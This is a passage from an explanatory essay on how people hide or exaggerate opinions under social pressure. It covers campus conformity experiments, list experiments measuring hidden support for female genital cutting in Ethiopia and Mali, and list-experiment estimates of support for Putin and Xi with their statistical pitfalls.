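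Braghieri tested this by using the San Diego students' answers to predict whether they called themselves Democrats and whether they had offered any money to Athlete Ally. He collected both facts before students learned whether their answers would be private. The table gives a standard measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.82 means that, given one Democrat and one other student chosen at random, the prediction ranks the Democrat as more likely to be one 82 percent of the time.

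| Prediction | From private answers | From public answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is a Democrat, from the sensitive statements | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Offered money, from the statement on transgender athletes | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Is a Democrat, from the placebo statements | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the third is not. Braghieri fitted and scored the predictions on the same students, which probably inflates all the figures somewhat but should inflate both columns alike. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, that by another measure public answers were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones. Even so, someone who heard the public answers would sort Democrats from other students far better than by guessing.

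Real listeners also make mistakes that the model's ideal listener does not. Braghieri paid a separate group of students for accurate predictions of the others' answers. Orlando reports that these students tended to take public statements as authentic when nobody drew their attention to social pressure. But when Braghieri asked San Diego students to infer private answers from public ones, they overestimated how much their peers had distorted their views. An earlier group at Santa Barbara, which had seen two worked examples, did not systematically overestimate the distortion. Students seem to know that people adjust their opinions in public but to have little idea by how much.

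### Punishing people for being right

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested whether people who had only gone along with a group would also criticize someone who had not conformed.

In the first experiment, 52 undergraduates joined what they believed was a group wine tasting over a computer network. Each tasted three cups, A, B and C, all poured from the same bottle of nonalcoholic wine, with vinegar added to C. Before rating them, the student saw ratings from four other tasters, who praised A and rated B below C. After the student's turn, a fifth taster rated A and B the same. All five of these tasters were fictitious. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. A random half believed their grades would be public, and the rest believed their grades would be anonymous.

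Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 went along with the group and rated B below A, although the two were identical. These students gave the lone dissenter lower marks than the four who had agreed with the group if they graded in public, but higher marks if they graded anonymously. The other students favored the dissenter in both conditions.

Some of the 27 may not have been pretending. Eleven students rated B above A, against the group's opinion, so people evidently imagined differences between the two cups. If they were equally likely to err in either direction, 11 or more would have preferred A without any pressure. But the students rated the wines before learning which condition they were in, so sincere preferences cannot easily explain why grades depended on whether others would see them.

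A second experiment, with 76 students at another university, replaced the wine with a deliberately unintelligible essay by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Sixteen students rated the essay privately and gave it 1.56 on average, between a C and a D. The other 60 rated it in public after four invented students had praised it, and gave it 2.73, about a B minus. This comparison does not separate the effect of having an audience from the effect of learning that four apparently able students admired the essay, which may have led some raters to conclude that they had missed something.

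Students' grades of one another provide a cleaner comparison, because all the graders had seen the same praise. Those who had rated the essay highly graded the dissenter lower than the others in public, but about the same in private. If the group had fully convinced them, they should have thought less of the dissenter in private too. Some could still have been partly convinced, and Willer and colleagues allow that outside the laboratory, conforming and enforcing might change what people believe.

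In a small pilot with 18 students, invented tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, but the real students ignored them and rated it well below the others. This suggests that mild pressure from strangers works mainly when people are unsure of their own judgment, as they might be about a difficult essay. These students also had nothing to lose by grading a stranger. People might be less likely to enforce a norm they doubt if it meant losing a friend, or more likely if they depended on the group.

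The third experiment tested whether enforcing a norm makes a person's public support for it look sincere. Forty-five students read about a person who had publicly praised the same essay, and guessed what that person had earlier written about it in private. Half of them also learned that the person had given a critic of the essay a low mark for competence. These students guessed a private rating of 7.7 out of 10 and were less inclined to suspect pretense than students who read that the person had graded everyone equally, who guessed 6.3.

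Observers may be harder to fool elsewhere. *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2017) argues that people are often alert to the possibility that an enforcer is covering up a private deviation, and its subtitle points to "entrepreneurial" enforcement as the suspicious kind. That may be compatible with the essay experiment, where the person had not gone looking for someone to criticize, since the researchers had supposedly asked everyone to grade everyone.

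Counting people who criticize dissenters is therefore a poor way to measure support for a norm. It could have misled a researcher at the wine tasting, and members of a real group who count this way may overestimate how many of their neighbors support the norm.

### Whether the private answer is the true one

In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury assumes that people are more candid in private than in public, as does most research of this kind. But randomizing the audience does not by itself establish that the private answer is closer to what people think.

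Students may also answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. A student alone with an anonymous slider might leave it near the middle, while one who expects classmates to read the answer might stop to think. The average private answers in Braghieri's experiment were on the acceptable side of the midpoint, so carelessness in the private group alone could make the public group look more conformist by pulling the private average toward the midpoint. But the private answers predicted party and donations better than the public ones did, and careless answers should have predicted them worse. The placebo answers also did not shift in public, although a general increase in care should have affected some of them. For instance, agreement that parents should limit children's time on smartphones averaged 7.3 in private, well away from the middle.

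It is harder to keep answers private from the researcher. In San Diego, students had signed up through a university system that held their names, and some may not have believed that their answers were anonymous. If they adjusted their private answers for this reason, the experiment underestimates the effect of an audience. Willer and colleagues avoided asking people directly what they believed about the wine, because they reasoned that anyone who had told the researchers their opinion would feel pressure to act consistently with it. They inferred private beliefs from anonymous grades instead.

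Students may want to seem relaxed about alcohol among friends but responsible when a psychologist asks. If so, the Princeton students' average rating of their own comfort, 5.3, is too low, and part of the gap between it and the comfort they attributed to others arises because they present themselves differently to psychologists and to friends. This would not easily explain why the men's answers changed over the term while the women's did not, unless the men had stopped caring what the psychologists thought.

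Researchers can also ask people directly whether they have misrepresented their views. The College Fix's *88 percent of students pretend to have progressive views* describes 1,452 confidential interviews at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. The interviewers, who said they were interested in what happens when "orthodoxy" replaces belief, asked students whether they had ever pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. Eighty-eight percent said yes. A student who had pretended only once in four years could say yes, so the figure is compatible with Braghieri's small average shift. But it depends on students admitting their pretense honestly to the interviewers and not guessing which answer the interviewers hoped for.

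Finally, some people may have no settled view until they are with other people. A first-year student who has never thought about trigger warnings might sincerely give a different answer in a seminar than in an anonymous survey, because being in the seminar led them to consider a classmate who would be affected. In the first round at Santa Barbara, Braghieri also asked students to write about whether it is acceptable to disrupt talks by controversial speakers. Those who expected an audience were more likely to defend disruption and less likely to mention free speech. They may have suppressed an argument they believed in, or thinking about their readers may have brought other arguments to mind.

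Braghieri's predictions help somewhat here, because students' private answers about transgender athletes were a better guide than their public ones to what they had done with money. But the students had made that choice alone at a computer, in conditions much like those of the private survey. Their public answers might better predict how they would vote in a student meeting with their friends around them.

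Asking the same people again in private, some time after the audience has gone, would help to show whether the group had persuaded them or they had only been performing, since only those who had been performing should return to their earlier opinion. Of these studies, Prentice and Miller's comes closest to such a test, and the men in it did not return to their earlier opinion during the term. But they were still living among the students whose approval they wanted, so it is hard to know whether the change would have outlasted college.

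## Female genital cutting: a list experiment that found hidden support

Some of Braghieri's students may not have believed their answers were anonymous. A list experiment is meant to hide each person's view even from the researchers. Researchers in Ethiopia and Mali have used the method to study attitudes to female genital cutting, which means removing or injuring a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Cutting has no known health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and fatal complications in childbirth.

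In two Ethiopian studies, researchers found more support for female genital cutting when they protected respondents' privacy than when they asked openly. Campaigners and researchers have often described cutting as a convention that parents dislike but follow because they fear that an uncut girl will not find a husband. If these parents also feel they must defend the custom in public, a survey that protects their privacy should find less support than they admit openly.

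### The convention account and a test in Sudan

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested the convention account in Sudan. They set out a simple version of it in a manuscript of the study, *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. Some families cut their daughters and want cut wives for their sons, while others do neither. Cutting costs a family *c*, a successful marriage is worth *b*, and *b* is larger than *c*. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both have the same practice. If a share *p* of families cut, a family can expect

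*p* · *b* − *c* if it cuts, and (1 − *p*) · *b* if it does not.

Cutting is the better choice when *p* is above (*b* + *c*) / (2*b*). If *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 62.5 percent. Above it, more and more families cut until all of them do, and below it the practice dies out. Every family would be better off if nobody cut (4 instead of 3), but a family that stops alone gets nothing.

Development agencies have based campaigns partly on this reasoning. They work in a community until enough families are willing to stop cutting, then hold a festival where those families publicly declare that they have stopped. The other families are supposed to realize that uncut daughters can now marry, and stop too.

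If the model is right, nearly all families in a community should cut, or nearly none. In 2013 Efferson and colleagues tested this with about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Instead of relying on what parents said, they had photographers take pictures of the girls' feet, because families there almost always put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and at no other time in her early childhood. Doctors also asked each girl about cutting during a routine medical exam. One community had an estimated cutting rate of 100 percent. The others were spread out between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that did not.

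The researchers extended the model to let neighboring families sort themselves into separate marriage pools, one that cuts and one that doesn't, and found that a lasting mixture within a community was still impossible. They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures whether people link cut or uncut girls with positive words. The scores formed a single cluster centered close to zero, whereas two separate norms should have produced two clusters. This last result is weaker evidence than the cutting rates, because a noisy test could blur two clusters into one.

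Defenders of the convention account can reply that the pressure need not come through marriage. Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, describe the model as attributing the persistence of cutting to high social penalties for uncut women. These penalties could vary by household, for instance with how strict the grandmother is, so neighbors might behave differently even though they all care what others think. Efferson and colleagues say they have not shown that marriage prospects are irrelevant, and in every community some adults said their family would refuse a match over cutting.

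If this reply is right, social pressure still plays a role, but a whole community is less likely to switch once enough families declare that they will stop. According to UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, the researchers worry that declarations may simply gather the families who were already inclined to stop. This is a prediction, because the study did not test any campaigns, as Efferson told Dewedar of the news site SciDev.Net.

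Cutting rates also cannot show how many of the parents who cut their daughters would rather not, so researchers have to measure private attitudes.

### How a list experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know how many adults in a district support cutting. They randomly divide 1,000 people into two groups of 500. People in the control group hear four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. People in the treatment group hear the same four statements plus a fifth, "A girl should be circumcised." The control group agrees with 1.9 statements on average, and the treatment group with 2.3.

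Because the researchers assigned people at random, the treatment group should also agree with about 1.9 of the harmless statements. The other 0.4 comes from the fifth statement. Each supporter of cutting adds one to the count and each opponent adds nothing, so an extra 0.4 per person means that 40 percent support it. This is the difference-in-means estimator:

τ̂ = Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = 2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4

Here Ȳ₁ is the treatment group's average count and Ȳ₀ is the control group's. If 20 percent of another 500 people say they support cutting when asked directly, that is 20 percentage points below the list estimate, so half of the supporters appear to be hiding their view.

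The list estimate is much less precise than the direct one, because people also differ in how many harmless statements they agree with. Its variance is

Var(τ̂) = s₁² / N₁ + s₀² / N₀

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the counts in the two groups, and N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of people. If both standard deviations are 1, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 6.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for support then runs from 28 to 52 percent, and the interval for the gap from 7 to 33 points. The variance of the list estimate is about 12 times that of the direct one. This is fairly typical: Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025), in *Does it matter what others think?*, cite an estimate by Blair and colleagues that list experiments are usually 14 times noisier than direct questions.

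The estimate is also valid only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the harmless ones, and if people count the sensitive statement truthfully. De Cao and Lutz (2015) point out in *Measuring attitudes regarding female genital mutilation through a list experiment* that responses to the harmless statements don't have to be truthful if the first condition holds.

Researchers can partly check the first assumption. An extra statement cannot lower an honest respondent's count, so the share of people who agree with at least one statement, or at least two, should not be lower in the treatment group. Bertelli, Calvo and colleagues (2025), in *What one thinks, what one says and what one does*, asked men in Bamako, Mali, about eight lists. On one list, 99.5 percent of the control group agreed with at least one statement, compared with 97.7 percent of the treatment group.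 They dropped that list after a further test also suggested a problem. But researchers cannot use this check to detect people who leave out only the sensitive statement, because their counts look like those of people who honestly disagree with it.

### Choosing the other items

People are most likely to misreport their total when it would reveal their view of cutting. Someone who agrees with all five statements, including the one supporting cutting, might say "four" instead of "five," which is called a ceiling effect. If 5 percent of the treatment group understated their total this way, the group's average would fall from 2.3 to 2.25 and estimated support for cutting from 40 to 35 percent.

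A floor effect can occur at the other end, when a person who agrees only with the statement about cutting says "zero" for fear that the interviewer will guess which statement it was. This also makes the estimate too low. But Bertelli and colleagues point out that where opposition to cutting is the risky view, someone who agrees with nothing on the list might say "one" to hide that opposition, which makes the estimate too high.

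Researchers try to choose items so that few people agree with all or none of them. In *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting* (2018), Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues asked Ethiopian adults what they would want for a daughter or daughter-in-law. They expected going to college to be popular and early marriage to be unpopular. The other two items, working in the city and living close to home, seemed hard to combine. If most people want exactly one of these two, the pair adds one to most people's counts, which makes totals at either extreme less likely and reduces the variance.

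A double list can also improve precision. Everyone answers two lists, A and B, with different harmless statements. One group sees the sensitive statement on list A and the other sees it on list B, so each group is the other's control, and the researchers average the two estimates. If the estimates were independent and equally precise, this would halve the variance, and the margin of error in the example would shrink from 12 points to about 9. The gain is larger if people who agree with many statements on list A also do so on list B, because a group that happens to contain more such people then pushes one estimate up and the other down, and the errors partly cancel in the average.

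The two estimates should also roughly match, and a large difference is a sign of a problem with one of the lists. But if people leave the sensitive statement out of both counts, both estimates will be too low, and averaging them won't correct this. A second list also creates more chances for error. Gichohi and colleagues included one with the groups swapped, but could not use it because of translation errors.

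### Hidden support in Ethiopia

Ethiopia has banned cutting since the mid-2000s, but it remains common. In October 2012 De Cao and Lutz surveyed 848 women and girls aged 15 to 49 in Afar, a poor and remote region where an earlier survey had estimated that about 92 percent of women were cut. Each respondent held a few stones behind her back, moved one from her right hand to her left for every statement she agreed with, and then told the interviewer how many she had moved. The three harmless statements were about HIV, contraception and how couples decide on the number of children.

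The list method estimated that 39 percent of the women agreed that a girl should be circumcised, while 30 percent agreed when asked directly. The gap of 9.2 points has a standard error of 4.9, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 19. The size of the gap also depends on how neutral answers to the direct question are counted, since the list did not offer a neutral option. De Cao and Lutz counted women who gave neutral answers as not agreeing. Counting them as supporters raises direct support to 36 percent and shrinks the gap to less than 4 points.

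De Cao and Lutz estimated that women with little or no schooling hid their support most, with 47 percent in favor by the list method and 31 percent when asked directly. Women in areas where a charity taught sexual and reproductive health appeared to understate their support by 12 points. They were less likely than other women to support cutting openly, but the list experiment showed no significant difference between the two groups. The charity may have taught some women what to say without changing their minds. However, it did not choose its areas at random, and the published version of the study, *Sensitive survey questions* (2018), describes both patterns as suggestive but not statistically significant.

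Gibson and colleagues thought the Afar survey might have made women wary, because it asked about reproductive health and the interviewers came from a charity that opposed cutting. For their own survey in 2016, they hired professional interviewers who were the same sex as the respondents and didn't know them, and they asked nothing else related to cutting. They used picture cards so that people who couldn't read could follow the list.

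The researchers interviewed 1,620 adults among the Arsi Oromo, farmers and herders in south-central Ethiopia who traditionally have girls cut shortly before marriage. Nearly everyone knew cutting was illegal. In household surveys there, the share of women who said they had been cut fell from 90 percent in 2010 to under 20 percent in 2015. Since cutting is permanent, the drop suggests that many women had begun to conceal it.

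Of the 1,620 adults, 1,112 answered by the list method and 331 answered a direct question about cutting. The figures below average their answers about daughters and daughters-in-law.

| Group | Support when asked directly | Support by the list method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.7% | 22.4% |
| Men | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| Women | 7.1% | 26.7% |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| Aged 26 and over | 8.0% | 29.6% |
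| Never attended school | 12.0% | 19.4% |
| Attended school | 5.0% | 23.8% |

The overall gap of about 15 points is too large to be chance. The gaps were also statistically significant among women, people over 25 and people who had been to school. The largest gap was among older men with some schooling. When asked directly, 1 percent of them said they wanted cutting for a daughter and 4 percent for a daughter-in-law, while the list method estimated 40 and 50 percent. Gibson and colleagues argue that these men, who lead the villages and arrange marriages, may be keeping the practice alive. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals for the list estimates are wide, from 24 to 55 percent for a daughter and from 34 to 67 percent for a daughter-in-law. The researchers also searched many small groups for high support, and such a search tends to find groups whose estimates are too high by chance.

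The two studies disagree on who hides their views. In Afar it seemed to be women with little schooling, while among the Arsi Oromo it was people who had been to school. Most of these Arsi Oromo had attended for less than three years, so many of them would have counted as uneducated in the Afar study.

Both studies found more support for cutting than people admitted, which suggests that opposition had become the safer answer to give an interviewer. But the list method still indicated that most people privately opposed it, about 61 percent in Afar and 78 percent among the Arsi Oromo.

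Even the list answers do not fully separate people who value cutting from people who feel they have to go along with it. Gibson and colleagues asked what people would *want* for a daughter, and a mother who hates the practice but thinks her daughter needs it to marry well might honestly count it as something she wants.

### Newer surveys, with different results

Gichohi and colleagues ran a larger list experiment with 3,145 parents in five Ethiopian regions around the end of 2020 and found no hidden support. The share agreeing that a girl should be circumcised was 38 percent by the list method and 41 percent by the direct question. Allowing for sampling error in both figures, the list figure is probably between 9 points below and 3 points above the direct one. Hidden support on the scale that Gibson and colleagues reported is therefore very unlikely in this sample, though these parents came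 from other communities and answered several years later.

The survey is also better evidence than the list studies that people follow the practice while rejecting it. Among parents who disagreed that girls should be circumcised, nearly half already had a cut daughter. Some may have changed their minds after the cutting, but of the parents who disagreed and still had an uncut daughter, about a quarter planned to have at least one daughter cut.

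These parents also overestimated support for cutting. On average they guessed that 53 percent of the women in their village supported it, when 42 percent of the mothers in the survey did. Parents who overestimated support more were more likely to plan on cutting a daughter. They may have feared disapproval, or they may have assumed that others shared their own views (false consensus).

In 2023 the researchers had interviewers tell a random two-thirds of the parents in the experiment how many people in a nearby community had opposed cutting in the earlier survey. Among fathers, the share who planned to have a daughter cut fell by 8 percentage points, from 36 percent, and the share who would have a hypothetical daughter cut fell by 4 points, from 28 percent. Mothers' plans did not change. The first result comes from only 246 fathers, and both results are weaker when adjusted for the number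 of outcomes tested. The information had no detectable effect on what the fathers thought of cutting or on their guesses about other people, so it is hard to say why their plans changed. Nobody has checked whether the fathers carried out their plans.

By then, reported support among the parents in the experiment had fallen from 52 to about 15 percent in two and a half years, whether or not they had received the information. Gichohi and colleagues suspect that the drop was partly a real change in attitudes and partly a growing reluctance to admit support. The list experiment cannot show whether they are right, because it was part of the first survey, before the drop.

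In Mali, by contrast, direct questioning produced the higher estimate of support. Cutting is legal there, and Muslim organizations have helped defeat attempts to ban it. Bertelli and colleagues surveyed 1,200 men in Bamako in November 2022. When asked directly, 75 percent said they would have a daughter cut, but the list method yielded an estimate of only 53 percent. Many men seem to have concealed doubts about the practice, as one would expect from the convention account.

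| Study | Who answered | Statement or question | Direct | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cao and Lutz | Women in Afar, Ethiopia, 2012 | A girl should be circumcised | 30% | 39% |
| Gibson and colleagues | Arsi Oromo adults, Ethiopia, 2016 | Would want cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law | 8% | 22% |
| Gichohi and colleagues | Parents in five Ethiopian regions, around 2020 | A girl should be circumcised | 41% | 38% |
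| Bertelli and colleagues | Men in Bamako, Mali, 2022 | Would have a daughter cut | 75% | 53% |
| Bertelli and colleagues | The same men | A good wife is a cut wife | 68% | 43% |

A list estimate can also be low because some respondents may report a low number to distance themselves from a list that includes the sensitive item. *Using a list experiment to measure intimate partner violence* (2024) suggests that this happened in rural Ethiopia, where list estimates of violence were lower than those from direct questions and sometimes negative, which is impossible for a true share.

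This seems less likely to explain the results in Bamako, because more of the same men agreed that a disrespectful wife deserves to be hit when asked by the list method (44 percent) than when asked directly (33 percent). A floor effect is possible on the list about daughters, since 20 percent of the control group agreed with none of its harmless statements. But if opponents of cutting had said "one" to hide their opposition, actual support would be even lower than 53 percent.

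### Which answer is safe, and with whom

The men in Bamako apparently exaggerated their support for cutting and understated their support for hitting wives in the same interviews, so they weren't simply trying to sound traditional or modern. Bertelli and colleagues think the men adjusted their answers to what they took to be the prevailing view on each subject, after religious leaders had defended cutting and years of campaigns had opposed domestic violence. They raise the possibility of pluralistic ignorance but did not ask the men what they thought other men believed. *Correcting Misperceptions About FGM*, a registered plan for an experiment in Bamako in 2026, proposes to test whether correcting mistaken beliefs about others' views changes attitudes and intentions.

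The law does not reliably show which answer people consider safe. Cutting was illegal at the time of all three Ethiopian surveys, yet parents in the largest one did not seem to hide their support. Researchers could instead ask respondents which answer they think the interviewer would prefer, or randomly vary who conducts the interview. Without such evidence, they might assume that any gap between public and private answers means people secretly reject a custom, but among the Arsi Oromo the people hiding their views were mainly supporters.

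Researchers who misjudge which answer respondents consider safe could also misread differences between countries. Kudo suspects that cutting has declined in Burkina Faso because people's preferences changed, and notes that people there are much more averse to the practice than people in Mali. If that comparison relies on direct questions, Malians overstating their support could explain part of the difference.

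People may also face several audiences who want different answers. Among the Arsi Oromo, families arrange marriages, and the groom's family often makes a large payment to the bride's. A father there might tell an interviewer that he opposes cutting and assure his daughter's future in-laws that she will be cut. A list experiment can reveal what he concealed from the interviewer. Researchers would have to find out what he tells the in-laws to learn whether he is also hiding something from them.

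## Support for Putin: when the list method may create the gap

In Ethiopia and Mali, researchers used the gap between direct answers and list estimates to measure what people were hiding. Political scientists studying Vladimir Putin's popularity found the same kind of gap for Fidel Castro, whom Russians have no obvious reason to lie about.

Putin's approval rating stood above 85 percent in early 2015. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) examined how much of this support was sincere. The Levada Center, a respected Russian pollster, surveyed about 1,600 people in January and again in March. The control list named three politicians from parties that the government tolerated as opposition, and the treatment list added Putin. In January the control group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the treatment group 1.92, so the list estimate of Putin's support was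 81 percent, compared with 86 percent when people were asked directly. Lists that placed him alongside Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin gave an estimate of 79 percent in both months.

Each list estimate had a margin of error of about 10 points, too wide to rule out some concealment. But even the lowest put Putin's support at nearly four in five Russians, and Frye and colleagues concluded that his popularity was largely real.

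### The same gap for Fidel Castro

The team repeated the experiment in four surveys between November 2020 and June 2021. Putin's approval had dropped to between 63 and 69 percent when people were asked directly, and the list estimates ranged from 40 to 54 percent. Growing fear was one possible explanation for the gap. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, and the authorities arrested him when he came home in January 2021 and detained many of the people who protested. If fear explained the gap, Putin had probably lost his majority and ordinary polls did not show it.

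But the researchers had also run placebo experiments, which are list experiments about someone or something that people have little reason to lie about. The table gives some results from their follow-up, *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* (2023). Pavel Grudinin was a Communist Party candidate for president.

| Person | Survey | Direct | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | March 2015 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
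| Castro | March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 44% | 19 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Frye and colleagues doubt that fear explains Putin's gap in 2021. They think it more likely that the lists produced estimates that were too low and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they do not claim to have settled the matter. If fear were the explanation, Russians would also have been pretending to like Castro and Brezhnev, and exaggerating their liking for Castro much more than in 2015, while being quite open about Navalny, whom the state had just jailed.

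Some concealment is still possible. In March 2021, another list, with contemporary politicians, put support for Putin 24 points below the direct question, while support for Castro was 22 points below. If the method itself lowered both figures by 22 points, hidden opposition accounts for only the other 2 points of Putin's gap. The confidence intervals in the team's earlier memo, *Is Putin’s Popularity (Still) Real?* (2022), imply a margin of error of about 15 points on that 2-point figure, if the two gaps are independent. So up to about 17 percent of Russians could have been feigning support.

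The lists are more useful for tracking change, if their error stays about the same. Between March 2021 and June 2022, a period that includes the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, support for Putin rose from 63 to 84 percent when people were asked directly and from 44 to 63 percent when measured with the list of historical leaders. If Russians had merely become more afraid to criticize him, the direct figure should have risen much more than the list figure.

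Some of this support may depend on how many other people seem to support Putin. *Endogenous Popularity* (2024) reports experiments in four Russian surveys in which information about Putin's popularity changed how many people supported him. A person who comes to like Putin because everyone else seems to would count as a supporter in any list experiment, even if everyone else had been pretending.

### How a longer list can lower the count

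Frye and colleagues attribute the low estimates to artificial deflation, which is people's tendency to undercount the items on a list, and to undercount more when the list is longer. An invented example shows how this can produce a gap when nobody is hiding anything.

Suppose that Russians really support 1.1 of the three other politicians on average, and that 63 percent really support Putin. People skim the names and overlook some that they support. With three names they overlook 5 percent of them, and with four names they overlook 15 percent. The average counts are then

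Control group: 1.10 × 0.95 ≈ 1.05

Treatment group: (1.10 + 0.63) × 0.85 ≈ 1.47

The unrounded difference is just under 0.43, so the list estimate is 43 percent, which is 20 points too low. Slightly less than half of the error comes from supporters who overlooked Putin. The rest comes from people overlooking the other three politicians more often when a fourth name makes the list longer.

If the list named Castro instead of Putin, and his real support were 56 percent, the same arithmetic would give a list estimate of 37 percent, which is 19 points too low. A researcher who tested only Putin would probably blame fear for the gap, but testing Castro as well would lead them to suspect the list. The usual diagnostic tests are not enough to detect this problem, since Frye and colleagues found little sign of trouble in them apart from the deflation itself.

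If people overlooked names at the rates in this example, a list estimate of 23 percent for Navalny would mean that about 40 percent supported him. That figure depends heavily on the made-up rates, but Frye and colleagues also conclude that if the lists understated support for every politician, many Russians hid their support for Navalny when asked directly. They acknowledge that the size of the error may vary between politicians, in which case these lists cannot be used to measure any politician's popularity.

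Another kind of carelessness, picking a number at random, would instead pull list estimates toward 50 percent. People who do this average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5. Random answers could not have lowered the figure for Castro from 56 percent to 34, which is past 50, or the figure for Grudinin from 30 percent to 18, which is a move away from 50.

It is unclear why deflation was worse after 2015. Levada's interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, and Levada had taken over the random assignment from the researchers, but Frye and colleagues see no particular reason why either change should matter. Deflation also occurred with lists of ordinary statements instead of politicians. When they tried statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" in June 2022, the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

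Longer lists have had the opposite effect elsewhere. *Placebo Statements in List Experiments* (Riambau and Ostwald, 2021) found that in Singapore an extra item inflated the counts reported by people with little education. It recommends adding a necessarily false statement to the control list, so that both groups see the same number of items. Researchers cannot simply apply a correction estimated in Russia to other settings, because they may not even know the direction of the error in advance.

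### Larger gaps in China

In June and November 2020, political scientists ran list experiments online in China, with about 2,000 people each time. When asked directly in June, 94 percent supported Xi Jinping's leadership and 86 percent thought China's system of government was the best they could think of. The list estimates were about 65 to 70 percent for Xi and just over 50 percent for the system. The researchers attributed the gap to fear of repression, and thought real support might be lower still because people worried about online surveillance might not trust a list either.

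These gaps are not much bigger than the ones for Castro and Brezhnev, and the researchers reported no placebo experiment. But they tested for carelessness by asking about three harmless matters both directly and in a list, and around half of the respondents answered inconsistently. Excluding these people changed the results little, which is some evidence against careless counting as the main cause of the gaps.

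By the list method, nearly 40 percent of people would stay away from a protest against the government out of fear, compared with 8 percent by the direct question. This gap is harder to attribute to undercounting, which would have lowered the list figure. But the direct question went only to people who had already said they would not protest, and it made them choose between fear and support for the government's policies. Someone who felt both could choose support in the direct question and still agree with the statement about fear in the list. Random answers would also have pulled a small share up toward 50 percent.

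If Chinese respondents do overstate their support, fear may not be the reason. In a 2018 online survey of 1,602 people, 90 percent said they trusted the central government when asked directly, while the list method put the figure at 77 percent. The gap was larger among people who generally adjust their behavior to make a good impression, so some respondents may have been following a norm of respect for authority. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) also cites experiments in which Chinese citizens did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that the survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. Fearful people should have become more careful, unless they already assumed that the Party could see everything they wrote.

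Huang, Intawan and Nicholson's *In Government We Trust* used an implicit association test to try to bypass deliberate answers, and found that the Chinese public trusts the government at an intuitive level. The team behind the 2020 surveys objects that a test on a computer is not anonymous, and that people who have absorbed the threat of repression may automatically link the government with positive words. If so, the test cannot distinguish people who like the government from people who have learned to respond positively out of fear.

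### How large the bias is by subject

Blair and colleagues expected sensitivity bias on topics where their four conditions plausibly hold. Under an authoritarian government, the audience is the state, which could imprison someone for a wrong answer. Someone who has sold their vote might worry about the police, about looking poor to the interviewer, or about losing the politician's next payment.

The table gives the average gaps from the comparison of 264 list experiments with direct questions. A positive number means more people claimed the attitude or behavior when asked directly.

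| Subject | Expected error | Average gap in points (95% interval) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Voting in elections | Overreporting | +7 (−1 to 14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 (−2 to 9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 (−7 to 4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | −1 (−8 to 6) | 16 |
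| Attitudes to gay and lesbian people | Overreporting | −2 (−19 to 14) | 5 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 (7 to 21) | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |

The bias varies widely around the averages. For support for authoritarian regimes, Blair and colleagues predict that the true bias in a new study could be anywhere from 14 points of underreporting to 42 points of overreporting. For racial prejudice, their article gave a range of 16 points either way, but *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects this to between 5 points of underreporting and 13 of overreporting.

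Artificial deflation may have distorted these figures too. Across all topics, the average gap was 12 points where researchers expected overreporting but only 3.5 points where they expected underreporting. Deflation would create this kind of imbalance, because a list estimate that is too low exaggerates overreporting and masks underreporting. If people misreported by about 8 points in both kinds of study, and deflation lowered every list estimate by about 4 points, the average gaps would be about 12 and 4 points. The two groups of studies asked about different things, so the imbalance may have other causes. But deflation would also help to explain why people seemed, if anything, to exaggerate their racism.

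The comparison includes the four 2015 experiments on Putin, so its average for authoritarian regimes is based partly on some estimates that Frye and colleagues think were a little too low.

### A biased answer or a noisy one

Even a list that works perfectly can be a worse choice than a direct question, because its estimate is so much noisier. To compare the two methods, Blair and colleagues combine bias and noise in the root mean square error:

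total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

If half of the 2,000 people in a survey truly support a leader, but 60 percent say they do when asked directly, the bias is 10 points and the standard error is 1.1 points. The total error is then √(10² + 1.1²), or about 10.1 points.

For the list experiment, assume no bias and two groups of equal size. The variance is

[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

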